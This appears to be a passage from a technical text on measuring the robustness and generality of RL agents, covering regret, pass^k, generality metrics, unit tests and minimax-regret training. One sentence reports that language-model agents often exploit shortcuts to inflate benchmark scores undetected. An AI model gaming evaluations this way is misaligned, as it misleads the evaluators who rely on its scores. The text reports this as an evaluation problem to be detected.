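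The probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts, often written $\text{pass}^k$, helps distinguish an agent that is reliable in some contexts and fails in others from one that is inconsistent within each context. If the agent's success rate in a context is $p$ and the attempts are independent, this probability is $p^k$ in that context, and the overall score is the average over contexts. An agent that succeeds half the time in every family has the same average success rate as "go left" when the families are weighted equally, but with four attempts it scores 0.06 and "go left" scores 0.35. As $k$ grows, the score approaches the share of contexts in which the agent never fails.

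This measure depends on what the tester keeps fixed between attempts. In family C, if a new coin toss places the prize each time, an agent that always goes left has a one in sixteen chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the tester repeats the episode with the same random seed, the prize stays in the same place and the chance is one half.

### Several training runs

Training is partly random, so two runs of the same algorithm can produce agents of different quality. To measure the effect of this randomness, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to imitate published studies, most of which had used only three or five. The median score across games was very unreliable. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

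The median also stays the same if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half, because it needs far fewer runs to detect an improvement. It is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it can hide failure in a whole task family. An agent that scores 0.9 in three families and 0 in a fourth has an interquartile mean of 0.9, and so does an agent that scores 0.9 in all four. They also recommend the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a target score. With a target of 1, it is 0.325 for the agent that fails in one family and 0.1 for the other.

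Agarwal and colleagues found that, across the full set of Atari games, newer algorithms had typically improved on average relative to human players, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were below human level. IQN had more runs above twice the human score than Rainbow did, while Rainbow had more runs above the lower thresholds. A single average would suggest that one algorithm is simply better, which these results don't support.

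Agarwal and colleagues compute error bars by redrawing the runs at random within each game, allowing repeats, and recalculating the summary many times. They use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This captures the uncertainty from having few training runs. But the method treats the set of games as fixed, so even a narrow interval doesn't show how well an agent will perform in a new task family.

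### Impossible tasks and unknown optima

Suppose a further family, E, has no prize behind either door. Every policy scores 0 there, so worst-case return is 0 for every policy and no longer distinguishes "go left" from "go green". Both policies have a regret of 0 in E because the best achievable return is also 0, so their maximum regrets remain 1 and 0, respectively.

The same problem affects training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a program called the adversary designs mazes for an agent that is learning to navigate. If the adversary is trained only to lower the agent's return, it can build mazes in which walls cut off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from these. An adversary trained to raise the agent's regret gets no reward for an unsolvable maze.

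Computing regret requires the best achievable return in each context. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that this is generally unavailable. Mazes are an exception, because a program can find the shortest path. Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe a standard navigation measure that uses the shortest path in *Defining AI Agents*. A failure scores 0, and a success scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the agent took, so an agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps when 10 would do scores 0.5.

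In other tasks, a tester can use the best average return that any person or program has achieved. The true optimum may be higher, so this gives only a lower bound on regret. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent, the antagonist, on the same mazes and estimate regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. If both agents fail at a solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is large.

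Their estimate can also be too high because, to reduce noise, they compare the antagonist's best attempt with the main agent's average. In family C, the average success rate is 50%, but the best of four attempts succeeds 94% of the time. The estimated regret would be about 0.44, although the true regret is 0. The formula therefore suits tasks in which luck plays only a small part.

### Generality and difficulty

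All these measures count a failure at an easy task the same as a failure at a hard one. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) argue that no agent with limited resources can do everything, so a fully general agent is one that solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They therefore measure how much an agent can do separately from how closely its success depends on task difficulty.

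Let $\psi(h)$ be the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty $h$. Its capability $\Psi$ is the area under this curve, and its spread $S$ measures how far the curve is from a single step down:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}.$$

Generality is $1/S$. A normalised version runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an agent whose success rate is the same at every difficulty. The following agents have equal capability on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

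| Agent | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Solves only tasks above 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The method can reveal specialisation even when the boundaries between task families are unknown. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, two agents each solve 15 of 24 items. The first fails every item from one domain, easy or hard, while the second fails only hard items, across all domains. Judged by how much scores vary from task to task, the first agent seems more general, because its failures are spread over many tasks. Ordering the items by difficulty reveals its low generality.

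The same pattern appeared in a letter-series test, in which 48 people and 12 computer programs worked out the missing letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that suited this method but failed at simple series of other types.

A low value can have different causes, though. An agent that always passes one family and always fails another of equal difficulty has a flat curve at 50%, and so does an agent with a 50% chance of passing each task. Telling them apart requires repeating the same tasks or looking at the results by family.

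The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. If A is easier than B, "go left" solves the easy tasks and fails the hard ones, so its normalised generality is 1. If B is easier, the same results give −1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish intrinsic difficulty, which is based on properties of the task such as its size or the memory it requires, from extrinsic difficulty, which is based on how often other agents fail. If most of the other agents trained only on A, they will fail in B, and B will count as hard under the extrinsic measure. "Go left" will then appear perfectly general because the other agents share its weakness.

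Intrinsic measures avoid this problem, but the results can depend on which one researchers choose. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that classify iris flowers, using two reasonable measures of how hard each flower is to classify. The first measure was based on how many similar flowers belong to another species, and under it more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). The correlation between capability and generality was 0.11 under the second measure, which was based on the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the flower. The most capable program was a neural network under the first measure and a much simpler linear method under the second.

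Low generality sometimes indicates that the difficulty scale is wrong. Ten rats had to recognise a new odour among up to 71 they had already smelled, and their success declined only slightly as the number grew. If memory has a fixed capacity, success should drop sharply once that capacity is full, but the rats may not find the task much harder with more odours. It is difficult to rule out a wrong scale when comparing task families, because a task with three cups and a task with twelve holes differ in more than the number of hiding places.

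### Choosing the tests

The measures described so far summarise only the tests that somebody chose to run. Testing an agent on new instances of a familiar family shows whether it has memorised its training levels. To find out how it copes with a new design, a tester has to hold out whole families. If several families are available, the tester can train on all but one, test on the family left out, and repeat with a different family left out each time. Each repetition needs new training, so this takes a lot of computation.

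Agents may cope better with a numerical change outside the training range than with a change of structure. Dennis and colleagues trained agents in mazes from three sources: random placement of blocks, an adversary that minimised return, and their own regret-based adversary. When only the number of blocks was outside the training range, the agents generally still did well, although those trained with the return-minimising adversary did worse with 50 blocks. In a hand-designed labyrinth, agents trained with the regret-based adversary succeeded in 40% of trials, those trained with the return-minimising adversary in 10%, and those trained on random mazes in none. A report should therefore state how the tests differ from the training contexts, because "out of distribution" covers both kinds of change.

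Every held-out family also needs its own control tasks, because an agent that passes the controls in one family may fail them in another, as the trained agents in the object-permanence study did.

Testers can also disturb familiar tasks. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust-Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which a program can alter what the agent observes, the reward it sees, its actions or the environment. The disturbance may be random or adversarial, constant or occasional. It can be present in both training and testing, or only in testing. The second setting is more informative about context-specific competence because the agent has not trained with the disturbance. Gu and colleagues report significant deficiencies in both the standard and the robust algorithms they tried.

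*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) uses unit tests, an idea from software engineering, to test agents in situations too rare to turn up in a random test. A unit test checks a program on one input for which the programmer knows the right output. The agents play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup together. Each test begins in an unusual situation with an obvious right response, such as when there is a finished soup on a counter or the partner has stopped playing. Since irrelevant details can change what a trained agent does, Knott and colleagues made several versions of each situation with the cooks and objects in different places.

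None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-designed planning agent scored 86% on tests with unusual states and 95% on tests with unusual partners, so the tasks were possible. Unit test results also often conflicted with the average reward that agents earned with 20 held-out partners. When Knott and colleagues used positions from games between people as starting points for training episodes, agents passed more unit tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Judging by average reward alone would have meant rejecting a change that made the agents more robust.

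The planning agent also scored 75% on tests designed to require memory of the partner's behaviour, although it has almost no memory. Knott and colleagues take its high scores as evidence that the tests reward reasonable behaviour, but the scores are also evidence that an agent can pass many of the memory tests without remembering anything. Unit tests also cannot cover situations that nobody has thought of. To find more such situations, Knott and colleagues watched trained agents play, then joined in and deliberately behaved in ways that would be unusual for a person.

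An automatic search can find further failures, like the mazes in which skilled navigators never reached the goal. In a cooperative game, however, a search that controls the partner can make success impossible, for example by having the partner block the delivery counter for the whole episode so that no agent can serve a soup. A search for high regret instead of low return would not select this partner, since no agent could have done better. But a partner that blocks the counter only when the agent begins by fetching an onion would still produce high regret. This partner is equivalent to a buddy environment, and failing with it is only weak evidence of incompetence. One can restrict the search to plausible partners, but someone then has to decide which partners are plausible.

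Evaluators of language-model agents face similar problems. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2025. It runs agents on nine benchmarks using the same software, reports their costs and automatically analyses their logs. According to Lassiter and Bent, agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores, and existing evaluations seldom detect this. Evaluators can find a shortcut in the logs even if they have no held-out task family in which it fails.

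### How many tests are enough

Even a perfect record leaves room for failures. If an agent's true failure rate is $f$, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is $(1-f)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Perfect record | Failure rate still possible |
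|---|---|
| 36 out of 36 | 8.0% |
| 191 out of 191 | 1.6% |
| 359 out of 359 | 0.8% |

Burden and colleagues used these numbers of hidden-object tests in the chick, grid and cup families. An agent must pass 299 tests in a row to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate below 1%. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the success rate of an agent that never succeeds. In the labyrinth, the agents from random mazes failed all 50 trials, which is still consistent with a success rate of almost 6%.

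The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the 359 cup tests were 36 layouts with about ten near-identical versions each, and the agent always passed or failed all versions of a layout, the effective sample size would be 36. The labyrinth trials have a similar weakness because they came from five training runs with ten trials each. A 40% success rate could mean that each of the five agents succeeds 40% of the time, or that two always succeed and three never do.

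Testing more instances of each family can't make up for testing too few families. Suppose the three families in a test are a random draw from all the families that matter, and the agent masters all three. By the same formula, it could fail in up to 63% of the others. The agent would have to master 59 randomly drawn families, with no failures, to bring this limit below 5%. In practice, researchers do not draw families at random, so these limits are only a rough guide.

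### Training for the worst case

A measure that exposes a weakness can also serve as a training objective. Robust training looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return, and minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret:

$$\max_\pi \min_c V(\pi, c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\pi \max_c \text{Regret}(\pi, c).$$

Robust training and minimax-regret training both give a rare context as much influence as a common one. This can lower average performance when the agent cannot tell two contexts apart. Families B and D, for example, look the same but have the prize behind different doors. If 90% of episodes come from B, always opening the green door gives the best average, although it never succeeds in D. Both methods instead lead to a policy that picks a door at random, which raises the success rate in D from 0 to 50% but lowers the overall success rate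 from 90% to 50%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure in D would be.

Minimax-regret training doesn't waste effort on impossible tasks. Dennis and colleagues compared it with minimising return, using a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop while an adversary pushes on its joints. They gradually raised the adversary's strength until it matched the robot's. The return-minimising adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. The regret-based adversary had to keep the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better with new masses and levels of friction.

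Regret can also produce a natural curriculum. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the main agent cannot. Once the main agent learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one. Dennis and colleagues prove that if success is clearly better than failure and some policy succeeds in every solvable environment, minimax regret selects a policy that also succeeds in all of them. But the theorem describes the ideal solution, and they acknowledge that training several competing agents may not converge to it.

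Beukman and colleagues identified a case in which an agent stops learning too early under minimax-regret training. Their example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. An agent that guesses has an expected return of 0 in each, so its regret is 1, and no policy can get the larger of the two regrets below 1. The example also includes ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve for a reward of 0.9. Its regret in these never exceeds 0.9, so the adversary keeps presenting the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing more to learn. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped mazes therefore satisfies the minimax-regret objective even if it fails in every ordinary maze.

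Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent in stages. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible maximum regret, they fix its behaviour in the situations that arise in the highest-regret mazes. They then continue training on the remaining mazes with the same objective, and repeat the process. They prove that each stage preserves the original guarantee and never raises the maximum regret in the remaining mazes. In experiments where some regret was unavoidable, the method clearly outperformed standard regret-based training.

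The fixed behaviour can still hurt the agent's performance in later mazes that begin the same way, because the agent cannot change it until it sees a difference. The full guarantee also requires the stages to continue until they cover every maze, which Beukman and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.
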